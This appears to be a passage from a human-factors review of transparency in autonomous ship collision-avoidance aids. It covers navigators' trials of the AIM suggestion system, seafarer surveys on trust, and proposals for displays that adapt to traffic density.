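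Participants valued the play-ahead function most. This matches the students' request for a fast-forward function in *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships* and the preference for forecasts in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*. Participants also found AIM easy to use, but several called it a black box and wanted to know how and why it produced its suggestions. Wärtsilä had not disclosed the algorithms in detail, even to the researchers. Participants also worried about information overload. One opposed adding functions to electronic charts because "You have more functions than most people know about". If that is true, navigators may also fail to find and use hidden layers.

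The navigators' opinions of AIM depended partly on whether its suggestions confirmed their own plans. They tended to dismiss AIM if an early suggestion conflicted with their plan, but tolerated later conflicts better if the early suggestions matched. A navigator's rating of a display may therefore reflect the first few suggestions as much as how the display presents them.

The project report, *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation* (Weber, Aylward and colleagues, 2022), compared the plans that participants wrote down before each run with AIM's suggestions and the ships' actual tracks. In 40 of 55 comparisons, the navigator had planned the same type of manoeuvre as AIM's main suggestion, though often a later and larger one. The researchers judged that AIM had probably changed the navigator's actions in 11 of 29 runs. Across all runs, with and without AIM, navigators replaced only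 seven of their 58 plans with a clearly different manoeuvre, so at least four of those 11 changes must have been adjustments to the planned manoeuvre.

These figures show that AIM probably influenced navigators, but not that it improved their decisions. Weber and colleagues did not measure SA, workload, or whether the changes made the ships safer. They also give two conflicting accounts of the procedure. In one, participants wrote their plans before the instructor switched AIM on, and in the other, they could consult it while planning. If the second account is correct, some of the 40 matches may have been due to AIM.

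### Suggestions without enough context

AIM's automatic suggestion confused some participants whose ship was the stand-on vessel. They expected to hold course and speed, but AIM showed them a manoeuvre. The suggested track held course and speed for at least the first 15 minutes, and the manoeuvre came only after that, in case the other ships failed to keep clear. A few words beside the track could have explained this.

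The alternatives behind the tiles caused a different misunderstanding. One was a full 360-degree turn meant for emergencies, but it was not labelled as such, and some participants took it for an ordinary option. They had found the information but lacked the context to interpret it, so options hidden in a layer still need to be explained.

Play ahead has a more basic limit, because it assumes that all other ships will hold their course and speed. In one scenario, the ship Alpha was overtaking one ship and meeting another, Bravo, head-on from 12 nautical miles away. AIM suggested a turn to port for Alpha and to starboard for Bravo. Because they were facing each other, these turns would have taken both ships towards the same side. Play ahead on each bridge would have shown the other ship carrying straight on, so neither navigator would have seen the new conflict in the simulation. The navigators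 had time to correct the problem at 12 miles, but would have much less at three.

If the system does not predict what another ship will do, navigators cannot always do so correctly themselves. Participants' predictions were wrong in 42 of 109 cases, although these errors rarely forced them to abandon their own plans. Some participants suggested that ships should share their planned routes. This would give navigators information that no explanation of own ship's reasoning can provide, but it is useful only if the other ship follows its shared route.

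The timing of a suggestion also affects its content. AIM starts to suggest manoeuvres when a target's predicted distance at CPA and time to CPA fall below limits that the operator can set. The researchers chose half a nautical mile and 24 minutes. A longer time limit produces earlier suggestions with smaller turns. If the navigator does nothing, AIM keeps recalculating, so someone who looks away for several minutes may return to a different suggestion. A permanent display would therefore need to make such changes noticeable.

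### What seafarers say they need

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* surveyed people from December 2025 to mid-April 2026. The survey asked them to imagine being the master of a ship, called late by the officer of the watch to an unclear encounter, which is much like a supervisor's position after an alert. The second of its two encounters was busier, with four more vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy. Only 66 of the 166 people who opened the survey completed it.

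Trust in the assistant was almost the same in both scenarios. Respondents mostly disagreed that it was suspicious or unreliable, but were neutral on whether it deserved their trust. They showed little anxiety about technology in general, and older respondents were not reliably more anxious than younger ones.

In their comments, respondents expected an assistant to save time and support situation awareness. They also feared information overload, distraction, extra alarms, and wrong advice caused by failed sensors or jammed satellite positioning. These fears are reasons to be selective about what appears on the bridge. But respondents did not compare different arrangements of the information, and they could study the pictures without steering a ship, so their stable trust ratings do not show that the same display would work equally well in simple and dense traffic.

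Other stated preferences concern the traffic more than the system's reasoning. In their review of 100 studies, Zhang and colleagues describe a survey of 32 people in which 17 wanted better CPA-based tracking to give earlier warnings, 11 wanted onboard cameras with a 360-degree view, and 5 wanted large displays showing all vessels at once. In another study they cite, participants said that knowing which variables a system used and how it weighted them was critical to their trust.

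Zhang and colleagues conclude that explanations improve understanding more consistently than they improve trust. Their effect on trust depends on whether the system is reliable and predictable, whether it supports the task, and what biases people bring from their training. The review does not measure whether reliability and predictability matter more than transparency. A clear explanation of a bad plan ought to reduce trust, so it would be a mistake to keep adding detail to a display in the hope that navigators will trust a planner that often gets its manoeuvres wrong.

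### Adapting the display to the traffic

In *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems*, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) reviewed 14 empirical papers and found that researchers' emphasis had shifted from constant, high transparency towards adaptive transparency, in which the information shown changes to suit the person and the circumstances. This shift does not establish that adaptive displays work better for navigators.

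Zhang and colleagues propose an adaptive design for remote operators. The software would monitor traffic density, visibility, collision risk and data link quality, and estimate the operator's state from signs such as slow responses and recent interventions. It would then choose whether to show an overview, the reasons for a plan, its uncertainty, alternative manoeuvres or instructions for an emergency takeover. Zhang and colleagues have not tested this design.

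Porathe proposed a concept in which one operator supervises up to six ships in quiet waters, spending about ten minutes of each hour on each ship. When a ship needs attention, a standard display would use coloured alerts and a short list of options to help the operator catch up quickly. Porathe developed a prototype and had experts walk through it, a method that can expose confusing features but does not measure how well operators perform under pressure.

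The best argument for adapting the display to traffic is that navigators' needs seem to vary with it. Some of the officers who tried contrastive explanations found them redundant in encounters with one ship but potentially useful with several. A fixed display may therefore show too much in open water or too little in a busy strait. Automatic changes could also help navigators who lack time to search for a layer of information or would not think to open it.

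The main danger is that the software would assess the traffic from its own list of targets. Suppose a display adds detail whenever at least two vessels are due to pass within a mile. In the crossing with the undetected fishing boat, the system counts only one such vessel, so it keeps the simpler display. The supervisor then gets the least help checking the system's picture of the traffic when that picture is wrong.

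Choosing a trigger is also difficult. If it were based on the number of vessels, one ship beside a shoal would count as a simple situation, even if own ship had almost no room to manoeuvre. If it were a predicted passing distance of one mile, a panel could repeatedly appear and disappear as the prediction varied around that value. Keeping the panel open for a few minutes would prevent this but would add some clutter. Even a well-chosen trigger would change the screen as traffic became busier, when the navigator has the least attention to spare for working out what is new.

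A safer compromise would keep the planned track, own ship's role and the marks on detected vessels always visible over the radar picture. More of the system's reasoning could appear in a reserved space when traffic became complex, and the navigator could open or close it at any time. Navigators could then check for missed vessels without relying on the software to judge when traffic is complex. This is a design argument, and researchers would need to compare the design with a fixed display in encounters where the system had missed a vessel.

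In studies so far, navigators have tried proposed routes, transparency layers, contrastive explanations, and AIM, which makes a suggestion automatically and shows alternatives and simulations on request. None of these studies reports comparing information that is always visible with the same information opened on request, or testing a display that adapts to traffic complexity.
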